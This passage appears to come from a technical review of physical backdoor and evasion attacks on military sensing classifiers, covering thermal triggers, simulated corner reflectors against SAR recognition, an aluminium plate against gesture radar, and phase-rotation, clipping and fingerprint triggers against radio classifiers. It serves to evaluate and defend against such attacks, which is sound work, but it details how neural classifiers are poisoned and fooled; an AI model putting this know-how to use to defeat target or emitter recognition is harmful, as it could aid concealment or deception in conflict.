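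In *Adversarial Infrared Blocks*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023) hid hot and cold packs inside people's clothing and photographed the wearers at seven angles. At 3.8 metres, the person escaped detection every time. Between 5.4 and 8.6 metres, the success rate ranged from 40.8% to 100%, with no steady trend over distance. Angle made a larger difference than distance. At 5.4 metres, the attack always worked at 30 degrees but 40.8% of the time at 120 degrees.

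They also varied the grey level of the packs in stored images. Nearly black packs succeeded 73.9% of the time, but packs at about the same grey level as the person succeeded only 28.1% of the time. A marking has to differ from the object that carries it, and the attacker may not control the object's temperature. The cold packs stayed at 24°C, so they stood out against a human body but would be invisible on a steel hull at the same temperature.

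### Engines, sunshine and background

Unlike people, vehicles do not keep a nearly constant temperature. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) lists engines, exhausts, tracks and sun-heated parts as the features that make camouflaged vehicles visible in infrared. Their temperatures all change within minutes or hours. A board at 35°C stands out by 20 degrees on a vehicle that has cooled to 15°C while parked overnight, but it does not stand out on a part of the hull that the engine has warmed to 35°C.

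The same source notes that special coatings and heat management can reduce a vehicle's contrast. A crew using these measures for ordinary concealment may also cover the marking. The poisoned training images would have needed to allow for all these states, since a model trained only on cold vehicles with bright boards cannot be expected to recognise a bright board among hot engine parts.

Sunshine also changes the background. *ThermalDiffusion* (2025) reports that daytime thermal images have more contrast than night ones, and mentions solar reflections and the cool patches that shadows leave. Water looks cooler than the land around it by day and warmer after sunset. The *Caltech Aerial RGB-Thermal Dataset in the Wild* (2024) records this reversal between water and bare ground in aerial images.

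Between those extremes, a vehicle and its background radiate equally and the vehicle fades from view, an effect called thermal crossover. *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022) tested detectors on aerial video of a highway in Virginia. The thermal models did badly at noon, probably because of the warm asphalt and the camera's low resolution, and the asphalt still had a strong effect just after sunset. A 2018 study that used thermal cameras on drones to look for people found that the ground can hold the day's heat for several hours. Its detection rates were best in the morning, but it included too few flights to separate the effect of time of day from other causes.

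A heated trigger may stay visible at thermal crossover, when the vehicle does not. This is little use to an attacker who wants a tank reported as a truck, because the detector must first detect an object. An attacker who wants the tank to disappear gains nothing either, because the tank is already invisible then. Passive film is visible at different times because its appearance depends on what it reflects. At the same vehicle temperature, it can look very cold under a clear sky and almost normal under warm, low cloud.

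### Rain, distance and cooling

Yin and colleagues present thermal detection as a way to see in heavy rain. A warm vehicle may well remain visible, but a marking on it is harder to detect. Rain cools surfaces towards a common temperature, which reduces the contrast of anything warm. Water also emits strongly at these wavelengths and blocks most of the radiation from the surface beneath, so a wet metal film should look more like the wet paint next to it. None of the experiments described here tested a trigger in rain, so the size of the effect is unknown.

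Air absorbs and scatters some infrared radiation on the way to the camera. A common approximation is that the temperature difference the camera sees shrinks exponentially with the distance $R$:

$$\Delta T(R) = \Delta T_0 \, e^{-\beta R},$$

where $\beta$ is larger in humid or hazy air. Take 0.2 per kilometre as an illustration of clear air and 1 per kilometre for poor conditions. A marking 10 degrees warmer than the vehicle then appears 3.7 degrees warmer at 5 kilometres in the clear air. In the poor conditions, it is down to 3.7 degrees at 1 kilometre, 0.5 at 3 kilometres and 0.07 at 5 kilometres. The camera in the public driving set can distinguish about 0.06 degrees, so at that last distance the marking is barely above the noise.

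The camera's scaling can recover part of this loss if everything in view is far away, because it stretches the remaining temperature range. But it stretches the noise by the same amount, and it can't help if a warm object in the foreground sets the top of the scale.

Small markings fail sooner than these figures suggest. *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) describes the smallest temperature difference that an imager can resolve as

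$$\Delta T_{\min} = a\,e^{bf},$$

where $f$ is the fineness of the detail and $a$ and $b$ are constants for that imager (this $a$ has nothing to do with the earlier line fit). Doubling the distance halves a marking's size in the image and so doubles $f$, which raises the contrast needed exponentially, while the air lowers the contrast available. A trigger one-fifth as wide as the vehicle therefore fades long before the vehicle does. *AirflowAttack* (2026) adds that turbulence, which comes from differences in air temperature, is a well-known cause of poor long-range thermal images. It would blur a small marking first.

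A marking that someone heats once and leaves also cools. If the air and the hull stay at a steady temperature, the difference shrinks roughly as

$$\Delta T(t) = \Delta T_0 \, e^{-t/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ depends on the marking's material and thickness and on the wind. With $\tau$ at 15 minutes, a 10-degree difference is down to 3.7 degrees after a quarter of an hour, 1.4 after half an hour and 0.2 after an hour. An attack that depends on such a marking has to happen soon after someone has heated it, and on a moving vehicle the wind would shorten the time further.

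Chemical packs and electric heaters last longer. Hu and colleagues report that their hot packs held an average of 53°C for six hours and their cold packs held 24°C for four. But those packs sat inside clothing, which insulates them. A steel hull would carry heat away from a hot pack and warm up around it, so the pack would probably fail sooner and the marking would lose its sharp edge over time. A model trained on images edited to include a crisp rectangle might then be given an image of a blurred patch.

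## Reflectors and image patterns as triggers for radar target recognition

A radar measures how much of its own pulse an object sends back, not the object's colour or warmth, so the natural candidate for a physical trigger is a piece of metal that returns a strong echo. Recent backdoor studies of radar images instead change the pixels of the finished image, which is easier. To judge a claim about a real reflector, an evaluator therefore has to rely on the physics of radar imaging, simulated evasion attacks, and one experiment in which a real radar recognised hand gestures.

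### How a radar builds its image

Lemeire and colleagues, who simulated a radar like the one that recorded MSTAR, describe four steps.

1. As the aircraft flies past, the radar sends out identical pulses. Each is a "chirp", whose frequency changes steadily during the pulse.
2. Objects on the ground reflect every pulse. The aircraft moves between pulses, so the distance to each object changes slightly, and so do the timing and phase of its echo.
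3. The receiver measures the echoes, removes the carrier frequency and samples what is left. The samples form a table, with one row for each pulse and one column for each moment after it.
4. A program called the range-Doppler algorithm works through the table in both directions. It separates objects by their distance and by how their phase changes from pulse to pulse, and so gathers each object's echoes into one place.

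Most recognisers receive only the strength of each pixel in the finished image, not its phase.

Along the line of sight, the sharpness of the image depends on the range of frequencies $B$ in each pulse. Across it, the sharpness depends on the angle $\Delta\varphi$, in radians, through which the radar moves around the target while it collects the echoes:

$$\delta_{\text{along}} \approx \frac{c}{2B}, \qquad \delta_{\text{across}} \approx \frac{\lambda}{2\,\Delta\varphi}.$$

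Here $c$ is the speed of light and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. MSTAR's radar had a bandwidth of 591 MHz, which gives a resolution of 25 cm along the line of sight. A smoothing step that suppresses false side echoes widens this to about 30 cm. The wavelength was 3.1 cm, so to get a resolution of 30 cm across the line of sight, the radar must move through an angle of about 3 degrees around the target. At a distance of 4.5 kilometres, that is about 235 metres of flight.

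At this resolution, a metal object smaller than 30 cm shows up as a single bright dot, whatever its shape. Paint makes no difference unless it changes how the surface reflects radio waves. A radar trigger with a recognisable shape, like the squares and flowers that researchers used against cameras, would need several reflectors spaced well apart.

### Bright points that come and go

Most of a vehicle's echo comes from a few places, such as flat plates that face the radar and corners where plates meet. Engineers call these places scattering centres. Yue and Xu (2026), in *Intrinsic Scatterer Representation for Forward Scattering Modeling of Complex Radar Targets*, build a target's whole response from six simple shapes: a plate, two plates meeting at an angle, three plates meeting at a corner, a cylinder, a cylinder standing on a plate, and a sphere. The response at radar frequency $f$ and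 viewing direction $\Lambda$ is the sum over all the scattering centres $m$:

$$S(f,\Lambda) = \sum_m P_m(f,\Lambda)\, M_m(f,\Lambda)\, e^{j\Phi_m(f,\Lambda)}.$$

$P_m$ describes the effect of the wave's polarisation, $M_m$ describes how strongly the shape reflects at that frequency and angle, and $\Phi_m$ is the phase, which depends mainly on the distance.

Echoes in the same pixel add as waves, so they can strengthen or weaken each other. If a reflector returns an echo of strength 3 and the piece of hull beside it returns one of strength 1, the total is 4 when the echoes arrive in step and 2 when they arrive out of step. Moving the reflector a quarter of a wavelength farther from the radar, about 8 millimetres for MSTAR, changes the total from 4 to 2. A trigger can therefore look different on two vehicles of the same type, or on one vehicle before and after a bumpy drive.

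The strength $M_m$ can change even faster with direction. A flat surface of length $L$ reflects a radar beam like a mirror, and its echo is strong only within an angle of about $\lambda/2L$. At MSTAR's wavelength, this angle is less than one degree for a plate one metre long.

Yue and Xu tested their model against measured MSTAR images of SLICY, a test object made of simple shapes. At an azimuth of 0.952 degrees, six scattering centres dominated the image. At 3.952 degrees, three of the six, all extended surfaces, had disappeared, leaving only bright points at their ends. SLICY has large, plain surfaces, so the effect may be weaker on a cluttered hull. But the example shows that a model may learn little about a flat metal trigger from images taken 24 degrees apart, the spacing that a 5% dose allows on MSTAR.

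Yue and Xu then compared simulated and measured images of SLICY at 303 azimuths. On average, 92% of the bright points the model predicted had a match in the measured image, but the model predicted only 57% of the bright points the radar recorded. They attributed the difference to background clutter, imperfections in the real object and echoes that bounce several times. An attacker who simulated whole vehicles to make poisoned images would face the same gap, and it would probably be wider for a tank. Simulating only the reflector and adding it to a recorded image, as Lemeire and colleagues do, avoids much of the problem.

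### Speckle

Between the bright points, a radar image is grainy. A patch of grass the size of one pixel contains many blades and stones, each returning a faint echo with its own phase. These echoes may add up in one pixel and cancel in the next, so an even field appears as a mixture of light and dark dots. This grain, called speckle, is multiplicative, so a field that is twice as bright is also twice as noisy.

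Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, use the standard description, in which a pixel's intensity $x$ follows a Gamma distribution:

$$p(x) = \frac{L^L x^{L-1}}{\mu^L\,\Gamma(L)}\, e^{-Lx/\mu}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average intensity of the surface, $L$ is in practice the number of independent images, or looks, averaged together, and $\Gamma(L)$ is a constant that depends only on $L$. The standard deviation of the intensity is $\mu/\sqrt{L}$.

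With a single look, the chance that a pixel is more than $k$ times as bright as the average is $e^{-k}$. In an image of 128 by 128 pixels, about 110 of the 16,384 pixels will be more than five times as bright as the average by chance alone, so one more would be hard to notice. If the processing averages four looks, the expected number drops to about 0.05, or one pixel in every twenty images. The averaging makes the image coarser, but a trigger lost in the speckle of a single-look image could stand out in a four-look image from the same radar.

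Speckle also makes the attack harder. An object whose echo is no stronger than that of the grass around it looks different from each direction, because the surrounding echoes add up differently each time, so the model has no stable feature to learn. A bright metal reflector avoids this problem because one strong echo dominates its pixel, but speckle does not hide it either. The argument that speckle conceals triggers therefore applies mostly to faint patterns added digitally after the image has formed.

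### Patterns planted in finished radar images

Backdoor research on overhead images began with photographs. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) illustrates backdoor attacks with pictures from a land-use dataset and with the wavelet attack by Dräger and colleagues, neither of which involves radar.

In *CMo-IABA*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe their backdoor attack as the first on SAR image classifiers. The article came out in July 2026 but has a 2025 reference number, so the claim probably reflects the field when they wrote it. By January 2026, Hou and colleagues were already comparing defences against such attacks.

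Zeng and colleagues start from a random selection of pixels with random noise added. A genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters the better candidates, then looks for patterns with a high attack success rate that change the image as little as possible. The search rejects patterns if the backdoored model's accuracy drifts too far from that of a clean model. It measures the change to an image as

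$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2},$$

where $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the brightness of pixel $i$ before and after the change. The researchers tested the method on MSTAR and on FUSAR-Ship, a set of ship images from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3, with six kinds of network. They report that it outperformed five earlier attacks both in success and in how little it changed the image.

A trigger with a small $d$ can still be physically implausible. Raising 100 scattered pixels by one grey level gives the same $d$ as raising a single pixel by ten levels. A small reflector could produce something like the single-pixel change, but no object on the ground could produce the scattered one. The search has no step in which a radar forms the image, so the evidence level is digital insertion.

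The study by Hou and colleagues is mainly about defence in federated learning, but it describes an attack in detail. In federated learning, participants exchange model parameters instead of images, which suits radar data that allies may be unwilling to share. Each participant's update counts in proportion to the number of images it holds. If one participant has a tenth of all the images and marks a fifth of them, the marked images make up 2% of the total. A dishonest participant can do more than mark images, since it controls its own training and can alter the update it sends. The others cannot inspect its images, because federated learning is meant to keep them private.

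Hou and colleagues give two reasons why a trigger is harder to find in radar images. Most of the energy in these images is in gradual changes of brightness, not fine detail, so a faint, broad pattern can hide among them. Speckle can also mask a small change. Both reasons follow from the statistics of radar images, but the strength of the second depends on the number of looks, as the figures above show. The attack adds its trigger digitally to stored images from MSTAR and from OpenSARShip, a collection of ship images recorded by the Sentinel-1 satellites. Scharf and colleagues also used digital insertion when they planted a single background pixel in MSTAR images.

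These studies show that networks can learn faint patterns in radar images, as expected from the results for photographs. They provide little evidence on whether an object could produce such a pattern. A real reflector turns with the vehicle, while a pattern that occupies the same pixels in every image does not. If a reflector sits 2 metres from the centre of a vehicle, viewing the vehicle from the opposite side moves the bright dot by 4 metres, or about 13 times the width of the smallest detail in an MSTAR image. In Li and colleagues' tests on photographs, moving a small square by two or three pixels halved its success unless the poisoned images had included such shifts.

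A digital trigger could matter to a military user only if the attacker can change images after the radar has formed them, for instance on the computer that stores or forwards them. Someone with that access could alter the recogniser's output more directly. The owner's best protection would then be ordinary computer security, and a reflector's effect in the field would be irrelevant.

### Simulated reflectors and an unpoisoned classifier

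A corner reflector consists of three metal plates joined at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. A radar pulse that enters it bounces between the plates and returns the way it came. Yachts carry such reflectors to show up on ships' radars. According to Lemeire and colleagues, one reflector gives a strong echo over about 90 degrees of azimuth, far more than a flat plate, and its brightness changes little between the different heights in MSTAR.

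The attack used simulated corner reflectors, about 30 cm on each side, to try to fool unpoisoned classifiers. Any wrong answer counted as a success, and the attacker knew the model and the radar's specifications but not the aircraft's direction of approach. The main target was AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR, which was 99.6% accurate on ordinary test images. The fooling rate below is the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassified when the reflectors were present.

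| Simulated reflectors | What the attacker knew of the viewing direction | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four, placed at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| Three, positions chosen by search | Nothing | 40.7% |
| Four, positions chosen by search | Nothing | 69.1% |
| Eight, positions chosen by search | Nothing | 82.2% |
| One, position chosen by search | To within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One, position chosen by search | Exactly | Up to 99.2% |

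(These figures come from the current version of the study. An earlier version gave others.)

The last row describes the attacker that earlier studies assumed. Its result is a best case, since Lemeire and colleagues tested the reflector on the same image they had used to position it. The result drops to 69.1% when the attacker doesn't know the direction, even with three more reflectors.

For someone assessing a backdoor, the most useful figure is the 7.4%, which estimates how often reflectors confuse a clean model when nobody has tuned their positions. It is one of the four error rates in the comparison of clean and poisoned models. Suppose a poisoned classifier is wrong about 90% of vehicles with reflectors and 1% of those without. By the subtraction given earlier, about 82 of the 90 points come from the poisoning. If the attacker had instead chosen positions that fool a clean model 69.1%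 of the time, the poisoning would account for only about 20 points. The evaluator therefore needs to know how the positions were chosen or, better, to try the same reflectors in the same positions on a clean model. Random placement in the simulation could also put reflectors on open ground beside the vehicle, so the rate for reflectors attached to the hull may be higher than 7.4%.

Reflectors tuned against one network often worked on others. Those tuned against AConvNet fooled AlexNet, a general image network, 76.9% of the time. MobileNetV2 was the hardest network to fool, whichever model the attacker had used for tuning. As with the thermal bulb boards, this transfer is a disadvantage in a backdoor trigger.

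A reflector on the ground beside the vehicle may also be able to act as a trigger, provided that the chip passed to the classifier includes it. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), an evasion method that slightly warps the image, is based on the finding that background clutter noticeably influences SAR classifiers. Shaya's tests with the vehicle erased also suggest this influence.

### What the simulation leaves out

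Lemeire and colleagues state that the literature contains no validated end-to-end flight test of a physical attack on SAR recognition, and that every evaluation in the field, including their own, is a simulation. Ruan and colleagues reached a similar view in 2024. Some earlier designs are physically impossible because they put reflectors in a vehicle's radar shadow, where no pulse arrives.

MSTAR stores its images on an arbitrary scale, so no one can calculate how bright a given reflector would look next to a given tank. Lemeire and colleagues instead assumed that a reflector facing the radar would be half as bright as the brightest point on an average vehicle. If real reflectors are much brighter or dimmer, all the rates in the table could change.

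The assumption matters more if the recogniser scales each image to its brightest pixel. A reflector twice as bright as anything on the vehicle would halve the brightness of everything else in the image, much as a hot exhaust does in a thermal picture. The clean model might make mistakes because the vehicle is fainter. Any test of a reflector as a trigger should first check whether it causes such mistakes in the clean model.

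The simulation also does not model shadowing, so a reflector stays visible even when the hull or turret would block it. The real coverage would be smaller. The simulation leaves out rough surfaces and the blur that appears when the aircraft strays from its planned path.

Height is a further complication. A radar places an object by its distance, and a raised object is closer to the aircraft than the ground beneath it, so it appears shifted towards the radar. The shift is

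$$s = h\tan\psi,$$

where $h$ is the object's height and $\psi$ is the radar's angle below the horizontal. A reflector 2 metres up shifts by 0.6 metres at 17 degrees, the angle of MSTAR's usual training images, and by 2 metres at 45 degrees. On the image, the same reflector on the same turret would then sit in a different place relative to the hull. Lemeire and colleagues describe each reflector's position with two horizontal coordinates, so their results do not appear to include this effect. A model that learned the trigger from images taken at one height might not recognise it from another, even if the reflector is equally bright.

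The simulated attack assumes that someone can place and point each reflector precisely. Lemeire and colleagues note that the computed positions may block hatches, sensors or moving parts, and that the reflectors may need adjusting after the vehicle moves. A backdoor could tolerate less precise placement, because the attacker can train the model on reflectors in many positions. But each extra position needs its own poisoned images, and the usual MSTAR training set has fewer than 300 images of each vehicle.

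### Would a model learn a reflector?

A network may be able to learn a corner reflector as a trigger, because the reflector is bright and compact and stays bright over a wide range of directions. Networks can also learn to depend on much less, such as the single background pixel in the experiment by Scharf and colleagues.

Vehicles are full of natural corner reflectors. In computer models, Yue and Xu's method found 16 places on a simplified ship, and 55 on a bomber, where two plates meet and could return a strong echo. Not all of them reflect strongly from any one direction, but if a model learns to treat one extra bright dot as the sign of a truck, nearly every vehicle will have bright dots that could confuse it. The thermal detectors poisoned by Yin and colleagues had the same difficulty with very small warm spots, and their accuracy on unmarked objects fell sharply. To be easy to distinguish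 from a vehicle's own corners, a reflector trigger would have to be unusually bright or consist of several reflectors in a distinctive arrangement, and either would be easier for an analyst to notice.

The directions covered by the poisoned images would matter too. When Lemeire and colleagues tuned the reflectors on images 90 degrees apart in azimuth instead of 10, the fooling rate fell from 69.1% to 37.0%. They were choosing reflector positions, not training a model, but a similar problem probably affects both, because what works from one direction gives limited information about what works from the next.

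### A metal plate in front of a real radar

The nearest test on real radar hardware comes from Bi, Singha and colleagues, in *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*. Their radar was a commercial development board operating at 76 to 81 GHz, a band car radars also use. It produced a sequence of 32 maps of distance and angle for each hand gesture, rather than SAR images, and a neural network classified the sequence as one of six gestures, such as a push, a pull or a left swipe.

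Bi and colleagues assumed that an operator collects recordings from many contributors because radar data is scarce, and that the attacker is one of these contributors and has no control over training. The trigger was a square of aluminium, 2 or 4 inches wide, taped to the attacker's body. Three volunteers performed the gestures 8,640 times in a dormitory hallway, at distances of 0.8 to 2 metres and up to 30 degrees to either side. Without poisoning, the network was 99.42% accurate. Bi and colleagues carried out the attack in a classroom, so the model could not have relied on the hallway's furniture.

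Attacks meant to make a push look like a pull succeeded 84% of the time with the plate visible and 82% with it under clothing. Success was lower when the attacker chose a gesture with a quite different movement, a little over 60% or 70% depending on the gesture. Each figure is an average over 30 training runs, which makes it more reliable than results from the single runs common in this literature.

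Bi and colleagues used a high injection rate of 0.4. If that is a share of all the recordings, it is far more than an outside contributor could normally supply. If it covers only the gesture under attack, one of six, it is about 7% of the whole set. Accuracy on normal gestures also fell, to about 95% in the push-to-pull attack and 90% in an attack on swipes. Bi and colleagues simulated the radar echoes to choose where on the body to put the plate. They chose which of the 32 maps to poison using SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributes to a network's output. With neither method, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 48%.

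The best trained model responded to the plate every time at angles up to 30 degrees to either side, including angles that were not in the training data. It missed some attempts when the distance changed, which Bi and colleagues think is due to signal strength. Both results are for the best model only, so they are closer to an upper limit than to an average.

As in the car-park tests of heated boards, the published measures do not include how often an unpoisoned model misreads a person wearing the plate. The plate may cause some errors by itself or through an imprecise backdoor. In the attacks that used a different movement, the network misread 85% to 90% of the marked gestures but gave the attacker's chosen answer for only 60% to 70%. In the other errors, some 20 percentage points or more, it gave gestures the attacker had not chosen.

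| Study | Poisoned model | Trigger or attacking object | Radar data | Evidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Yes | Pattern of pixels | Recorded SAR images | Digital insertion |
| Hou and colleagues | Yes | Pattern added to stored images | Recorded SAR images | Digital insertion |
| Lemeire and colleagues | No, evasion | Corner reflectors | Recorded SAR images with simulated echoes added | Simulated sensing |
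| Bi and colleagues | Yes | Aluminium plate | Live indoor gesture radar | Staged physical test |

None of the four combines a poisoned model, a real reflector and a SAR image. The gesture experiment does show that a network can learn the effect of a metal object after a radar's signal processing. Like SAR, the gesture radar sends chirps, and it separates echoes by distance with similar mathematics. The smaller plate in that experiment is about 13 wavelengths across and the reflectors that Lemeire and colleagues simulated are about 10, so their sizes are comparable for the purposes of reflection.

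However, the differences are larger than the similarities. A plate on a moving person 2 metres away produces a large part of the signal the radar receives, whereas a reflector on a tank is one bright point among dozens. The gesture network could look for the trigger in 32 maps, while a SAR classifier usually gets one image. The volunteers also faced the radar to within 30 degrees, so the experiment covers a sixth of the directions from which an aircraft might approach a vehicle.

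The result for clothing probably carries over, because ordinary fabric tends to be at least as transparent at MSTAR's longer wavelength as at the one Bi and colleagues used. A canvas cover would therefore hide a reflector from people but not from the radar, and someone inspecting vehicles for unexpected reflectors would have to look under the covers. But a camouflage net that scatters radar waves could weaken the reflector's echo along with the vehicle's.

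## Transmitted signals as triggers for radio and emitter classifiers

A receiver that listens to other people's transmissions takes in signals made entirely by them, whereas a reflector can only return the pulse that a radar sends it. If the attacker is the one transmitting, the trigger can be a small change in the transmission, with no object to build, attach or hide. Published backdoor attacks on radio classifiers outnumber those on thermal cameras and SAR, but none of the experiments described here sent the trigger through the air to a real receiver.

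### Two tasks and one kind of recording

A digital receiver records a signal as pairs of numbers, the in-phase value $I$ and the quadrature value $Q$. Together they give the signal's strength $a$ and phase $\phi$ at one moment:

$$y = I + jQ = a\,e^{j\phi}.$$

If $I$ is 3 and $Q$ is 4, the strength is 5 and the phase is about 53 degrees. Engineers call each pair of $I$ and $Q$ values an I/Q sample. Many classifiers take these samples directly, often 128 or 256 at a time. Others first convert them into a spectrogram, a picture of how the signal's frequencies change over time.

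One task for these classifiers is to identify a signal's modulation, which is how the transmitter turns data into changes of strength and phase. BPSK uses two phases, 8PSK uses eight, and 16QAM uses sixteen combinations of strength and phase. Huang, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers*, note that armed forces need to identify the modulation of an unknown signal before they can jam it or imitate it. Much of the research uses the public dataset RML2016.10A, which has 220,000 short recordings of 11 modulation types at 20 noise levels. Researchers express the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). The signal is ten times as powerful as the noise at 10 dB, equally powerful at 0 dB, and a tenth as powerful at −10 dB.

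The other task, called radio-frequency fingerprinting, is to identify the individual transmitter. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that manufacturing leaves small imperfections in a radio's analogue parts. These alter the signal slightly without affecting how well the radio works, so two radios of the same model sending the same message produce different recordings. Civilian systems use fingerprinting to verify a device's identity. An intelligence service could use it to recognise a particular radio or radar, and so perhaps the unit that operates it.

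### An attacker who owns the transmitter

A trigger could reach a radio classifier by three routes, which require very different capabilities from the attacker. The emitter can change its own signal before sending it. A second transmitter can send the trigger at the same moment, so that the two signals add up at the receiver. Malicious software on the receiver can also alter the recorded samples, so the attacker doesn't have to transmit anything.

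The first route suits a military opponent best. For example, a rival's radio could add a fixed phase shift to everything it sends, causing an eavesdropper's classifier to label the shifted 16QAM signal as 8PSK. The rival's own receivers can correct for the shift without loss.

The opponent may also be able to poison the training data by radio, because a force that records foreign transmitters to train its recogniser is collecting signals the opponent controls. The force's own analysts usually assign the labels, so an opponent who only transmits is normally limited to correct-label poisoning, which is harder. Systems that take their labels from the messages themselves are an exception. *Robustness and Security Enhancement of Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification in Time-Varying Channels* (2024) describes rogue devices that transmit under false identities to contaminate the recordings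 on which a fingerprinting model later retrains. A military intercept service has less reason to trust the identities given in transmitted messages.

### Rotated recordings

*Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019) presented the first backdoor attack on a radio classifier. The US Army Research Office funded the work. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu rotated the phase of every sample in recordings of 16QAM signals by a fixed angle $\theta$ and relabelled the recordings as 8PSK. At test time, the attacker would send signals with the same rotation.

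The classifier chose between only these two types. With 100 poisoned recordings, the attack's average success rate over 50 runs was above 90% at every noise level tested, and clean accuracy stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu call this 10% poisoning, but their other figures show that the 10% is a share of one class's recordings. The poisoned recordings make up about 6% of the whole two-class training set.

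They applied the rotation to stored recordings, which makes this digital insertion. For this trigger, though, the distinction matters less than usual. If $h$ stands for everything that a fixed radio path does to a signal $x$, and $*$ for the way the path combines delayed copies of it, then

$$h * (e^{j\theta}x) = e^{j\theta}(h * x).$$

Rotating the signal before it travels gives the same result as rotating it afterwards, so fading cannot distort the trigger.

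A more serious problem is that the path also rotates the signal, by an angle that changes noticeably when the path length changes by a fraction of a wavelength. If this angle is equally likely to take any value, adding $\theta$ does not change that. Marked and unmarked signals then look the same, so a model cannot learn the trigger. A receiver that estimates the phase from the signal and corrects it does not help the attacker, because the correction also removes $\theta$.

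The attack worked, so the recordings must have shared some phase reference. One of the paper's results supports this. When Davaslioglu and Sagduyu randomly rotated the training recordings as a possible defence, clean accuracy at 10 dB fell from 80% to 52%, and it fell to 37% when they rotated the test recordings as well. A classifier that had learned to ignore the overall phase should have lost much less. The trigger may therefore have depended on a shared phase reference that an eavesdropper in the field would not have.

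### Poisoned recordings with correct labels

Huang and colleagues point out that classical methods, which identify a modulation from statistics of the samples, give the same answer after a rotation. An inspector who ran one on the training set would therefore find 16QAM recordings mislabelled as 8PSK.

Their own attack avoids this. They wanted a classifier to classify 8PSK as BPSK when the trigger, a short burst of random values, was present. They changed real BPSK recordings very slightly, so that a classifier's internal representation of each one resembled that of an 8PSK signal carrying the trigger. A classical method still identifies the altered recordings as BPSK, and their labels are correct. The trigger itself never appears in the training set, much as in the correct-label face attack by Dao and colleagues.

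The attack succeeded almost every time when the burst covered 40 of the 128 samples. But Huang and colleagues poisoned a large share of the BPSK recordings, 100 of 250 at each noise level, and the classifier again chose between only two types. They also needed a trained network to compute the alterations, and that network had the same design as the victim's.

In the test, Huang and colleagues assume that a second transmitter sends the burst, and they model the received signal as $y + t$, the 8PSK signal plus the trigger. Their earlier, fuller formula for a received signal includes fading, timing errors and frequency errors, but they leave these out when they add the trigger, so the burst reaches the classifier exactly as the attacker designed it.

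### Attacks on transmitter identification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can poison stored recordings but cannot control training. They trained a substitute model and used LIME, a technique that estimates which parts of an input a model relies on, to find the most influential stretch of each recording. A second network then generated trigger values resembling the target device's fingerprint.

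The recordings came from real Wi-Fi or LoRa (a long-range, low-power protocol) transmitters, with between 10 and 130 transmitters per dataset. With 10% of the training recordings poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time in most cases. Clean accuracy hardly changed on two of the Wi-Fi datasets. On the third, which covered 16 nearly identical radios, it fell from 93.9% to 87.6% for one network, a drop that an owner might notice.

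One comparison trigger was plain random noise, which a careful attacker might choose because it passes for ordinary interference. It worked against most networks, but against a recurrent network, which reads the samples in order, it succeeded only 16% of the time on one dataset and 29% on another. Converting the LoRa recordings to spectrograms weakened all the triggers. An evaluator therefore needs to know what form of data the recogniser receives, as with 8-bit and 14-bit thermal images.

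Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger*, attacked both tasks, with altered labels and with correct ones. They report attack success above 99.2% and a loss of clean accuracy below 0.6 percentage points, the best figures in this literature. They also assume the most powerful attacker, who works for the company that trains the model, adjusts the trigger and the model together, and later installs malware on the victim's receiver to insert the trigger.

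The correct-label version depends on that control. In ordinary training, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on each recording pulls the model towards the label on file. For the marked recordings $\tilde{x}_k$ with true labels $z_k$, Tang and colleagues instead minimise

$$\sum_k \frac{1}{\mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(\tilde{x}_k), z_k\big)},$$

which becomes small when the model is badly wrong about them. The labels on file are correct, but the training run works against them. An owner who trained on the same data in the normal way would not get this backdoor. And since the attacker already controls the receiver, it could change the classifier's answer directly, as with patterns added to finished radar images.

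*Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group as the LIME study, assumes an attacker with no access to the victim's data. The attacker downloads a general-purpose radio model, plants eight triggers in it, and republishes it as an improved version. Victims then train their own classifiers on top of it. A journal version, *Unveiling the Threat* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues), appeared in April 2026.

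Across five datasets and several model designs, the backdoored models misidentified 73% to 99% of marked recordings. Some of those errors would have happened without the marks. In one case, the backdoored model misidentified 89% of marked recordings and 33% of unmarked ones. The study also tested the triggers on unpoisoned models, a control that most of this literature omits, and accuracy fell by at most 5.75 points. Nearly all of the triggers' effect therefore comes from the poisoning.

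However, the attacker could not reliably choose which wrong identity the classifier would assign. Ideally the eight triggers would lead to eight different devices, but in the worst cases they led to only two. This backdoor could hide which radio is transmitting, but it would often fail to make one radio pass for a particular other one.

### Amplifier distortion as a trigger

The study with the strongest claim to a physical trigger is *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2025). Its signals use OFDM, the scheme behind Wi-Fi and modern mobile networks, which spreads data over many narrow frequency channels at once. The channels sometimes add up to a high peak, and a power amplifier cannot reproduce peaks above a certain strength $A$. It flattens them, keeping the phase $\Phi$:

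$$\tilde{s} = \begin{cases} s, & |s| < A \\ A\,e^{j\Phi}, & |s| \ge A. \end{cases}$$

The attacker raises some samples that lie just below the clipping limit, so that the amplifier clips more of the signal than usual. The extra distortion is the trigger. Salmi and Bogucka argue that this is more practical than earlier attacks because the signals are already poisoned when the receiver records them, so the attacker never has to break into a guarded dataset.

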